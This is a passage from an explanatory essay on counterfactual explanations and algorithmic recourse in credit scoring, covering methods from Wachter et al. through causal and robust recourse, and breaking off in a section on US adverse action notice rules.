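An examiner can run a model on any imaginary applicant, but a declined applicant mostly wants to know about one who is very similar to them and whom the lender would have approved. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed describing that person. In its example, a lender turns down someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have approved them if they had earned £45,000.

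A counterfactual explanation lists some features with their actual values, gives different values for them, and states the score the model would return if only those values changed. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and argued that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic. The applicant on £30,000 can check whether the lender had the right income and judge whether a pay rise would justify reapplying, without knowing what a neural network is. The EU's Court of Justice has since endorsed this kind of explanation in a credit case.

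The search that Wachter and colleagues used follows the model's gradient, so the software needs access to the model's internals, even though the applicant doesn't see them. Other methods, such as *GeCo* (2021), need only the model's prediction for each input they try. But access to the internals makes the search much more efficient, according to the survey *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019). A lender already has that access, so the difference matters mainly to outside examiners.

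### The search

Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the known outcomes. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead, to minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual record, x′ is a changed version of it, f(x′) is the model's score for the changed record, and y′ is the score the person wants. The first term is the squared gap between f(x′) and y′. The second is the distance between the two records. The number λ sets how much closing the gap matters compared with staying close to the original record.

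The software starts with a low λ, finds the best x′, raises λ and searches again, until the score is close enough to the target. The toy model R = 4uh + 2d shows why this is necessary. Take the declined applicant at (1, 1, 1), set the target at the threshold of 3, and measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in the three features. If λ is below 1/24, any change costs more than it gains, and the search returns the applicant unchanged. Above that, the best move is to lower utilisation until the score is 3 + 1/(8λ). (Lowering shortness of history does equally well.)

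| λ | Utilisation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.563 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 0.281 | 3.125 |
| 10 | 0.253 | 3.0125 |

The score approaches 3 but stays above it, and this lender denies everything above 3. In practice, the target has to be slightly below the threshold, or the explanation will describe someone the lender would also deny.

The search can also get stuck at a point that is better than every point nearby but isn't the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. They suggest that the other results can serve as alternative explanations.

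### What counts as a small change

The choice of distance d affects which counterfactual the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, the search tended to alter the grade-point average a lot and the exam score very little. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a drastic change in them added little to the distance. The search also produced fractional values for race, which was coded as 0 or 1. To avoid this, they ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result.

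Their eventual choice was an absolute distance in which each feature has its own scale:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of income is the median distance between people's incomes and the median income in the training data. Dividing a change by the MAD makes it count for less when people commonly differ by that much. A few very large incomes would inflate the standard deviation but barely affect the MAD.

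Penalizing absolute changes instead of squared ones keeps the explanation short. A squared penalty is close to zero for small changes, so the search moves every feature a little. An absolute penalty grows at the same rate from the first step, so the search concentrates on the feature that lowers the score most per unit of change.

One of the law students, for example, was black, with a grade-point average of 3.3, an LSAT score of 28 and a prediction well below average. With a squared distance, even after rescaling, the counterfactual changed the grade-point average to 3.4, the LSAT score to 33.4 and race to white. With the MAD-weighted distance, it kept the grade-point average at 3.3 and changed the LSAT score to 33.5 and race to white.

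In this example, the counterfactuals changed race for both black students and for none of the other three. Wachter and colleagues take this to show that the prediction depended on race. Because the exam score changed too, the result doesn't show how much of the gap was due to race, but anyone with the network could find out by changing race alone. Wachter and colleagues also warn that counterfactuals can't replace the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for bias.

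Their other example is a network that predicts diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight variables. They looked for changes that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, keeping every variable within the range seen in the training data. For one woman the answer was a two-hour insulin level of 154.3, and for another it was a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. Both changed records scored 0.51, presumably because the search stopped when it was close enough.

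Dividing by the MAD fails in lending if more than half of applicants have no missed payments, because the MAD for missed payments is then zero. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* adds that the MAD weights come from the training data, so someone who can only query the model can't compute them. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) mentions dividing by each feature's range instead, while *GeCo* combines the number of features changed, the total change and the largest single change. Nobody has shown that any of these distances matches how hard a change is for a real person. Wachter and colleagues left the choice of distance to future research.

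### The declined applicant's nearest approvals

All three features of the toy model run from 0 to 1, so it's reasonable to compare distances without rescaling. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the absolute distance gives two equally good counterfactuals. Lowering either utilisation or shortness of history to 0.25 brings the score to 4 × 0.25 + 2 = 3.

With Euclidean distance all three features move. Utilisation and history play the same role in the model, so call their common value t. A score of 3 then requires d = 1.5 − 2t², and the squared distance from the applicant is

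2(1 − t)² + (2t² − 0.5)²

Its derivative is 16t³ − 4, which is zero when t is the cube root of 1/4, or about 0.63. Delinquency is then about 0.71.

| Changed record (u, h, d) | Score | Absolute distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0.25, 1) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| about (0.63, 0.63, 0.71) | 3 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, removing the whole record of missed payments lowers the score by only 2 points, to 4, and the lender still says no, so this change isn't a counterfactual. Removing either of the other two features lowers the score by 4 points. Yet all three features have the same integrated gradients attribution, 2 points each from the zero baseline. The attributions divide up all 6 points, but the decision depends only on whether the score gets down to 3.

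Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give a more extreme case. Three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, are all switched on, the score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

and the decision is positive if the score is at least 1. The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ looks the most important. But switching it off only lowers the score from 22 to 2, which doesn't affect the decision. Only switching off both A₁ and A₂ does.

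One possible fix is to compute Shapley values for the decision itself, counting a positive decision as 1 and a negative one as 0. A₃ then correctly gets 0, and A₁ and A₂ get 0.5 each. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that a model in which switching off either A₁ or A₂ is enough to change the decision also gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The toy lender's denial gives the same values for utilisation, history and delinquency, so an applicant who saw them couldn't tell whether to fix one thing or two.

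Their own definition of a counterfactual explanation avoids this. It is a set of features that reverses the decision when all of them are reset to preset values, such as the population average, and that contains no smaller set that also does so. With zero as the preset value, the toy applicant has exactly two such explanations, utilisation alone and history alone. Delinquency is in neither, though it appears in the Euclidean counterfactual. The choice of counterfactual definition therefore determines whether the applicant hears about missed payments.

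### Changes a person can make

The original objective allows the search to recommend a different race or a younger age. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) searches over actions instead of points. For each feature, the user lists the possible changes and gives each a difficulty score. Age cannot change, and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. An integer program, which is an optimisation over whole-number choices, then picks at most one change per feature so that the model approves the person with the lowest total difficulty.

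The solver either finds the cheapest action or proves that none exists, and in their experiments it took less than a tenth of a second. A gradient search can't give that proof, because failing to find a change doesn't show that there isn't one. Suppose the toy applicant can do nothing about history or past delinquency and can't get utilisation below 0.3. The lowest possible score is 4 × 0.3 + 2 = 3.2, so this applicant has no recourse, which is worth knowing before spending a year paying down a card. (The toy model isn't linear, but with history fixed it becomes linear in what remains.)

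Ustun and colleagues also criticise Wachter and colleagues for assuming that a feasible change must appear in the training data. This seems to misread the method, since the objective allows x′ to take values that no real person had. They also fairly criticise the method for not restricting changes to ones a person could make.

They measure cost in percentiles of the population. A cost of 0.25 means that the person must move some feature by at least 25 percentiles, whichever changes they choose. Lenders can use this measure to audit a whole model. On 30,000 credit-card records, they trained several versions of a model with increasing pressure to use few features. The error rate hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse altogether. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, and they suggest replacing it with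 one for recent defaults. In another experiment, leaving people under 35 out of the training data raised the median cost for young adults from 0.14 to 0.66.

Whether the proposed changes are sensible depends on the list of permitted actions. In the second experiment, every feature except age and number of dependants could change. One of the changes proposed to a 28-year-old was to have one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The model would have responded that way, but no lender would want to give this advice in a letter.

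### Several counterfactuals at once

Even a feasible change may not suit a particular person, so it helps to offer several options. Starting the search at several random points often produces near-copies of the same answer. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for a whole set at once and reward variety. The reward is the determinant of a matrix whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + distance between them).

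For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − k², where k is the entry for the pair. The toy applicant's two nearest approvals, (0.25, 1, 1) and (1, 0.25, 1), are 1.5 apart in absolute distance, so k is 0.4 and the reward is 0.84. If the second suggestion were (0.3, 1, 0.9) instead, which also scores 3, the two would be 0.15 apart and the reward would be about 0.24.

Mothilal and colleagues also replace the squared gap. Many classifiers output a probability, and a squared penalty with a target of 1 keeps pushing that probability towards 1 even well past the approval threshold of 0.5. They use a hinge loss instead, which stops pushing at a fixed margin past the threshold. Their formula puts this margin at a probability of about 0.73, so the counterfactual can still require somewhat more change than the person needs. A final step undoes small changes to numerical features, one at a time,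 for as long as the decision stays favourable.

The method was tested on 500 people from each of four datasets, including loans from the company LendingClub and the COMPAS records. Nearly all of its suggestions reversed the decision. On the LendingClub data, its sets of ten suggestions were up to eleven times as varied as those of the simpler methods, but varied suggestions tend to be further from the person's actual record. In one COMPAS example, the counterfactuals included being white and facing a misdemeanour charge instead of a felony. The defendant can't act on either, but a lawyer might want to see the one about race.

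### Keeping the changed person realistic

The search for counterfactuals is mathematically close to a method of fooling image classifiers, in which tiny changes to many pixels change the label the classifier assigns. The altered images fool the classifier because they lie slightly outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must describe a person who could exist and who is similar to the original person. Limiting each feature to its observed range helps, but still allows combinations of features that nobody has.

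The Mahalanobis distance, which *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* discusses, can discourage such combinations because it takes correlations into account. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.8, raising one by a unit and lowering the other by a unit counts as three times as far as raising both by a unit. Another approach limits how unusual the changed record may be. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, use an isolation forest, a collection of trees that split the data at random. An unusual record usually ends up alone after a few splits, while an ordinary one takes many, so the search can reject records that separate too quickly. More recent methods combine several of these aims. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025)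 adds up penalties for distance, number of changes, implausibility and lack of variety, and someone has to decide how much weight each penalty gets.

### Exact search in trees

The scores of boosted trees change only in jumps, so a gradient search has no direction to follow, but an exact search is possible. Suppose a lender's trees add 4 points when utilisation is above 0.5 and shortness of history is above 0.6, and 2 points when delinquency is above 0.3. The three cut-offs divide all possible applicants into eight boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same score. The search therefore only has to check the point in each box that is nearest to the applicant. For an applicant at (1, 1, 1), the nearest approval is at a shortness of history of 0.6, an absolute distance of 0.4.

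Real models have too many boxes to check one by one. Fourteen features with ten cut-offs each make about 380 trillion. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses a constraint solver instead. The solver must choose one interval for each feature and one final group in each tree. These choices must be consistent, and the total score must give the desired decision. The solver discards whole regions at a time and can prove that its answer is the nearest. The user can also fix some features, allow others to move in only one direction, or add an isolation forest.

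According to Khouna and colleagues, approximate methods have suggested changes more than ten times as large as the smallest possible one. An applicant who needed to repay £500 might be told to repay £5,000, and would have no way of noticing the error. The errors may also be uneven, so that one applicant is given a nearly minimal change and a similar applicant a much larger one. Across ten datasets, including COMPAS and two on credit, the constraint solver that Khouna and colleagues designed did best overall, but they also report settings in which two older exact methods were competitive or better. Parmentier and Vidal, who developed one of these older methods, got exact answers within seconds on large datasets. That seems fast enough that a lender sending out refusals would have little excuse for using an approximate method.

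### What one approved point establishes

Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual gives a certain result, because the lender has run the changed record through the model. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a wavy curve on which someone wants a score of −10 or below. A straight line fitted at the person's current position predicts −10 where the true score is 91.5. The counterfactual is found on the curve itself, so this error can't occur. The toy lender will approve an applicant at (0.25, 1, 1) as long as the model and the rest of the record stay the same.

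A counterfactual shows the applicant one point on the other side of the threshold. If the search was exact, the applicant also knows that the lender would deny anyone whose profile is closer to theirs than that point. They don't learn where the rest of the boundary lies, or whether a larger improvement would also lead to approval. Mothilal and colleagues tried to measure how much more a set of counterfactuals reveals. They predicted the model's decision for each new case by copying the decision for the nearest known example, using only the original person and at most ten counterfactuals. For cases close to that person, this worked about as well as LIME did with 5,000 samples. They describe this as a best case for what a rational reader could infer, so real applicants probably learn less.

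A counterfactual also doesn't show how the model reached the score. A second lender might ignore credit history and use the score 4u + 2d. The applicant at (1, 1, 1) again scores 6, and the nearest approval by absolute distance is again a utilisation of 0.25. Someone who received only that explanation couldn't tell whether having a new file had counted against them.

Omitting delinquency could do more harm. Wachter and colleagues hope that counterfactuals will direct people to errors in their data, but neither of the two nearest approvals includes a change to missed payments. If the missed payments were somebody else's, correcting the record wouldn't be enough to get the loan, but the applicant would then need to lower utilisation only to 0.75 instead of 0.25.

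## Where counterfactual advice fails

Lowering utilisation to 0.25 is enough to get the declined applicant a loan under the toy model R = 4uh + 2d, but only if nothing else changes. Paying down a card can change other entries in the file, and the lender may have a new model by the time the applicant reapplies.

### Who chooses the counterfactual

Cutting shortness of history to 0.25 would work equally well, so a lender that shows only one change has to choose which one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides counterfactuals into necessary reasons, which are concise but don't always exist, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous when features have many possible values.

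*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that this choice gives lenders a new kind of power. A lender decides what interest rate to charge as well as whether to lend, so it also has to decide which loan the counterfactual is about. It could describe the change that would qualify the applicant for an expensive loan, because that loan is the most profitable. An applicant who only wants a cheap loan wouldn't learn how to get one, and might not realise that one was possible. The paper shows that nothing in the method prevents lenders from doing this, but it doesn't show that they do.

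One remedy is to show several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. Another is to let applicants experiment for themselves, as the company Credit Karma does with a credit-score simulator. But applicants can learn something about the model from every answer, which is a problem for the lender. Suppose someone knows that the toy model has the form auh + bd and that the threshold is 3. They can work out that a is 4 and b is 2 from two records exactly at the threshold, such as (0.25, 1, 1) and (0.5, 1, 0.5). Reconstructing a real model takes far more answers, but Barocas and colleagues still expect firms to resist giving applicants much freedom to explore.

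A lender could instead learn enough about the applicant's health, family and plans to choose the most useful counterfactual. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices. They would at least require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

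### What the advice takes for granted

Advice to change one feature assumes that a person can do so without changing the others. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a loan applicant could raise their income by finding a better-paid job, but that would reset their length of employment. If the model also uses that feature, the lender might refuse them again. Waiting for a raise would improve both features, so a smaller increase in income might be enough. An applicant told only about income would have no reason to think changing jobs was risky.

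The advice also assumes the lender can compare changes in different features on one scale. Suppose an applicant could qualify by earning $7,000 more or by staying in the same job for another year. If $5,000 of income counts as much as a year of employment, the raise counts as 1.4 years, so the lender recommends waiting as the smaller change. A competitor with different training data might equate a year with $10,000. The raise would then count as only 0.7 years, and that lender would recommend earning more. If instead six more months in the job were enough, and a raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait, whatever the scale.

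A third assumption is that nothing outside the credit decision matters. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance shouldn't stay in their current job just because a lender recommended a longer employment record. A higher income may be worth pursuing even when it isn't the quickest way to get the loan.

The model can also make the advice unsafe to follow. It might give higher scores to people who have been in their job for two to four years than to those who have stayed for five or more, so an applicant advised to stay longer in a job could be refused for staying too long. A lender can rule this out by constraining the score to move in only one direction as time in the job increases, but the other assumptions are harder to deal with. Barocas and colleagues recommend studying what previous applicants actually did and which of them later succeeded.

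### When changing one feature changes another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example of someone with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender approves the loan if

salary + 5 × balance

reaches $225,000. This person's total is $200,000, so an ordinary counterfactual would be a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people save 30 percent of their salary:

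balance = 0.3 × salary + U

Here U is everything else that affects the balance. To predict the effect of a raise, the software first calculates this person's U as 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. It then sets the salary to, say, $85,000 and recalculates whatever depends on it. The balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 140,000 = $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, whereas the ordinary counterfactual gave a figure of $25,000.

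Karimi and colleagues call such an action an intervention. They search for the least-effort set of interventions that leads to approval once all the consequences have followed, rather than for the nearest approved record. The resulting record can be further from the original than the nearest counterfactual is, because more features change. In this example, the raise still takes only about half as much effort, by their measure, as adding $5,000 to the balance.

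The advice can also fail when changing one feature changes another. The second toy applicant, at (1, 0.5, 0.8), scores 3.6 and could get the loan by lowering utilisation to 0.7. One way to do that is to open another card and leave it unused. But if the lender measures history by the average age of the accounts, the new card lowers that average and raises h. If h rises to 0.6, the score is 4 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 1.6 = 3.28, and the lender rejects the application again.

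Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on four features from the German Credit dataset. The model classed one applicant as risky, a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The ordinary counterfactual required him to be six years older. The causal method advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which in their causal model also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 such applicants, following the ordinary advice took on average 39 percent more effort with one type of classifier and 65 percent more with another.

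The ordinary method could not have done better in this comparison, because the causal search picks the action that takes the least effort among those that work. But it determines which actions work using a causal model that Karimi and colleagues assumed and then fitted with linear regression. If that model is wrong, the man could follow the advice and the lender could still classify him as a bad risk. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known, but argue that ordinary counterfactuals also rely on a causal assumption, either that features don't affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort. That is a fair reply, but it still leaves the lender without a causal model. Such a lender could at least tell applicants which features have to stay the same for the advice to work.

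### When the lender changes the model

Predictive multiplicity means that several models are about equally accurate but decide some individual cases differently. Suppose the toy lender retrains its model and the score becomes 3.75uh + 2.25d. The applicant at (1, 1, 1) still scores 6. But after cutting utilisation to 0.25, as the lender advised, the applicant scores 3.19, still above the threshold. A utilisation of 0.2 would have been low enough under both models.

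Robust recourse looks for changes that will satisfy many models. Robustness here concerns changes of model, whereas the earlier conflict between robustness and recourse concerned small changes in the applicant's features. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) starts from the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type that fits the training data almost as well as the best one, within a tolerance ε. Since nobody can list all these models, *ElliCE* approximates the set with an ellipsoid centred on the best model. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where changing the weights quickly worsens the fit, and wide where the data hardly constrain the weights.

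Take a linear model with weights θ for which a high score is good. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives a record x is

θ·x − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

The matrix H measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. ElliCE searches for the nearest record whose lowest score reaches the threshold.

Suppose the best model adds two features, each with a weight of 1, and the threshold is 1. Let ε be 0.02, and let H have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An applicant with zero for both features needs to raise either one to 1 to meet the best model's threshold. The square root term subtracts 10 percent of the first feature or 20 percent of the second from the score, so to satisfy every model in the ellipsoid, the applicant must raise the first to about 1.11 or the second to 1.25. The second feature requires more because the data constrain its weight less.

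The method guarantees that every model in the ellipsoid will approve the changed record. The actual Rashomon set may include models outside the ellipsoid, and for neural networks the method varies only the last layer of weights. Turbal and colleagues also prove that a larger ε always increases the distance between the applicant's current record and the changed one.

In their experiments, the more reliable advice required larger changes. They tested it on FICO, a lending dataset, using neural networks retrained from different random seeds. ElliCE's suggestions all worked for every network, at an average distance of 3.53. Suggestions from a competing method, T:Rex, had a shorter average distance of 3.12, but 17 percent of them failed for at least one network. In a harsher test, they perturbed the networks' weights. ElliCE's suggestions again always worked, but their average distance rose to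 5.06. T:Rex's averaged 2.77, and almost none of them worked for all the networks.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, starts from a list of competing models, which can be of different types, and a budget for how far the applicant can move. The method, ORPM, treats the search as a repeated game. In each round, one player proposes the affordable change that works best for a weighted mix of the models, and the other then gives more weight to the models that liked it least. If there are n models and the losses lie between 0 and 1, then after T rounds the total that the two players could still gain by changing strategy is at most

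2√(ln n / T)

plus the average error of the search. With 24 models and 200 rounds, the first term is about 0.25, which is a loose guarantee. It also applies to picking at random from the proposed changes. For a single piece of advice it holds only under further conditions, which linear models can meet. For neural networks, the software searches locally and has no bound on its error, so the evidence that it works is experimental.

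Jabbari also measured how much robustness disadvantages applicants. The following figures are for German Credit, with 24 linear models and a budget of 2, enough for an applicant to change one feature by two standard deviations.

| Requirement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A change that satisfies one model (average over the 24) | 92.5% |
| A change for each model, which can differ between models | 64.4% |
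| One change that satisfies all 24 models | 57.2% |
| ORPM's suggestion satisfies all 24 models | 57.1% |

More than a third of the applicants had at least one model they could not satisfy within this budget. Requiring a single change that satisfied every model lowered the success rate by only another 7 percentage points. With a budget of 5, ORPM succeeded 99.7 percent of the time, so most people could get robust advice if they were able to change much more. Decision trees were harder to satisfy, and with five of them on the COMPAS data, even a budget of 10 gave a success rate of only 78.5 percent.

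A bigger budget doesn't necessarily make recourse more equal. On Give Me Some Credit, another lending dataset, doubling the budget cut the gap in success rates between people under 40 and older people from 36.7 to 19.6 points. On COMPAS, doubling it widened the gap between men and women from 7.0 to 16.5 points. The confidence intervals in these comparisons were often wide.

A lender's next model may not be among those ORPM was given, so Jabbari also tested the advice on 50 new linear models. On German Credit with a budget of 5, 99 percent of ORPM's suggestions satisfied all 50, compared with 27 percent of ElliCE's. On Give Me Some Credit, ElliCE succeeded 99 percent of the time, while ORPM's success rate fell from 100 percent on the models it was given to zero on the new ones. The budget probably contributed to ElliCE's poor result on German Credit, since Turbal and colleagues set no limit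 on distance. Still, a lender couldn't safely adopt either method without testing it on the lender's own models.

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended change would get the loan even if the lender had since changed its model. This would shift the risk of retraining from the applicant to the lender, which controls the retraining. But it may oblige the lender to approve people who are no more likely to repay than before.

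### Lowering the score without lowering the risk

Suppose the toy applicant persuades a relative to add them to an old credit card, and this lowers shortness of history from 1 to 0.25. The score falls to 3 and the lender approves the loan, but the applicant is no more likely to repay it.

In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) use "gaming" to mean changing a model's decision without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. They call the first kind of change acceptance and the second improvement. In their example, a hospital uses vaccination status and symptoms to predict whether visitors have Covid. The easiest way to get in is to take cough drops, which hide the symptoms but don't treat the infection. The causal method of Karimi and colleagues would recommend the cough drops too, because it also aims only to change the model's decision.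 If the hospital had promised to admit anyone who followed such advice, it would have made what König and colleagues call a "binding commitment to misclassification".

Their alternative, improvement-focused recourse, adds the real outcome to the causal model. It looks for the least burdensome action that raises the probability of a good outcome to at least a chosen level, γ. Treating a symptom can't raise that probability, so the method recommends only actions that affect causes, such as vaccination.

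The applicant also wants to know the chance of being accepted. Suppose the model's predictions are still accurate on average after people have acted, so that the average predicted probability of a good outcome is γ. Let t be the acceptance threshold and η the share of people accepted. Those refused have a predicted probability of at most t, and those accepted have one of at most 1. So γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)t, and therefore

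η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

If γ is 0.95 and the threshold t is 0.5, the model accepts at least 90 percent. In Nair and colleagues' example, the bank declined anyone with an estimated default risk above 0.25, so applicants needed at least a 75 percent chance of repayment. With t at 0.75, the same γ guarantees acceptance for only 80 percent.

König and colleagues tested this on simulated data about programmers, where an employer predicts skill partly from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These are the results for ordinary counterfactuals and for improvement-focused recourse with γ at 0.95:

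| Advice | Accepted | Improved | Accepted by retrained models | Cost to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary counterfactual | 100% | 0% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |

The counterfactuals only recommended improving a GitHub profile, while the improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience. Gaming sometimes still worked after retraining. In a simulation of Covid screening, the counterfactuals improved nobody, yet the retrained models accepted everyone who followed them. König and colleagues also gave the improvement-focused method the correct causal model, which no lender has.

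An applicant might reasonably prefer advice that takes an eighth of the effort to follow. That is a worse choice for a loan than for a job interview, since a borrower who games the model and then defaults may be worse off than after a refusal. Improvement-focused advice is also of little help in contesting a decision. If a model penalises people for their country of origin, advice about causes will leave that out, so König and colleagues recommend showing them other counterfactuals as well.

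### When many people follow the same advice

One applicant who games a model barely changes the data the lender will use to train the next one, but thousands of applicants might change it substantially. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, return to the example of GitHub, where software can generate regular activity on a profile. If many rejected programmers use such software, activity stops being a sign of skill. The next model learns to ignore it, so the people who followed the advice are no better off than before.

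Advice is performatively valid if the best model trained on the new data accepts every record that the old model accepted, however much of that data comes from people who followed the advice. König and colleagues prove that, if the causal model omits no common causes, advice can fail this test for only two reasons. It may recommend changing an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, or it may depend on such an effect even when it recommends changing a cause.

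The second reason is less obvious, and they illustrate it with an invented population in which half the people have a degree. Everyone has a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Graduates are qualified for the job if their autonomy is above 0.45, and non-graduates if theirs is above 0.55. All graduates are active on GitHub, but non-graduates are active only if they are qualified. The employer accepts anyone whose record implies at least a 50 percent chance of being qualified. It therefore accepts all graduates, 55 percent of whom are qualified, and rejects non-graduates who aren't active.

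The people the model rejects all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. Suppose they follow the advice to get a degree. The degree actually qualifies those between 0.45 and 0.55, but they are only about 18 percent of the group. On paper, all the new graduates look the same as the old ones. If the new graduates make up 20 percent of the next training data, the share of qualified people among all graduates falls to about 43 percent. The next model then rejects every graduate, including those who already had a degree.

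To rule this out in general, the employer would have to stop using GitHub activity in its decisions, which could make them less accurate. But König and colleagues identify conditions under which advice about causes is safe anyway, for example when the hidden influences are drawn afresh each time, as the weather is. In their experiments, it was also safe outside those conditions. They compared the methods on five kinds of simulated data and on a model of college admissions fitted to real data. When they retrained the admissions model on data that included people who had followed the advice, acceptance fell by nearly 80 percent for both ordinary counterfactuals and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues. For improvement-focused recourse, acceptance didn't change in any of the settings. However, they designed the experiments so that changing an effect was always easier than changing a cause.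 The results therefore show how badly ordinary advice can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails.

König and colleagues advise institutions to recommend only actions that make the applicant better qualified. For a lender, this means naming an action as well as a feature. An applicant told only to reduce utilisation to 0.25 could pay down a card out of income, which reduces their debt and probably makes them a better risk. They could also move the balance to a lender that doesn't report to the credit bureaus, which lowers utilisation by the same amount but leaves them with the same debt.

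## Stating the reasons for a credit denial in the United States

An American lender has to give a declined applicant its reasons for the refusal, usually in a letter called an adverse action notice, but it doesn't have to tell the applicant what to do next. A lender with a complicated model will probably choose those reasons with an attribution method, so the method's baseline and treatment of interactions can determine which reasons the applicant reads.

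### What the letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Congress added the duty to give reasons for a denial in 1976. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the theory was that lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) describes the letter giving these reasons as an educational tool that helps people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes.

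Regulation B implements the act. Its section on these letters, CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender must either state specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. If the applicant asks within 60 days, the lender has 30 days to answer. The lender can't say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards, so the toy lender would break the rule if it wrote only that the applicant scored 6 and the limit was 3.

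The bureau's official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, has more to say about lenders that use scoring systems:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender can't omit a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car.
- The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short.
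- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

Many lenders combine a model with human judgment. If the applicant fails the model's scoring, the reasons for denial must come from the model. If the applicant passes but a loan officer then denies the application, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is borderline and an officer then denies the application, the reasons must come from both.

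The CFPB also publishes sample letters, including one with a checklist of common reasons, and a lender that uses them properly meets the requirement. A lender whose real reason isn't on the list can't tick the nearest one instead, according to the copy of the instructions on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. This matters more as models use more features, because a standard checklist covers only the factors lenders most often consider.

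The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires lenders to send a notice whenever they refuse credit based even partly on a consumer report, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. A separate provision covers people who get credit on "materially less favorable terms", according to the Federal Reserve.

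Those key factors don't count as reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because they explain the credit score and not the lender's decision. Suppose high utilisation lowered an applicant's credit score the most, but the lender refused the applicant mainly because of income, which its own model also uses. The lender has to disclose both the key factors and the reasons for the refusal, and the applicant has to work out that the key factors explain only the score.

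### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

The official interpretation allows various ways of choosing the principal reasons and describes two. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the factors where the applicant fell furthest below it become the reasons. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

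The two can disagree. Here is an invented scorecard on which more points are better and 90 is a pass:

| | Utilisation | Length of history | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined applicant | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Average near the passing score | 30 | 30 | 35 | 95 |
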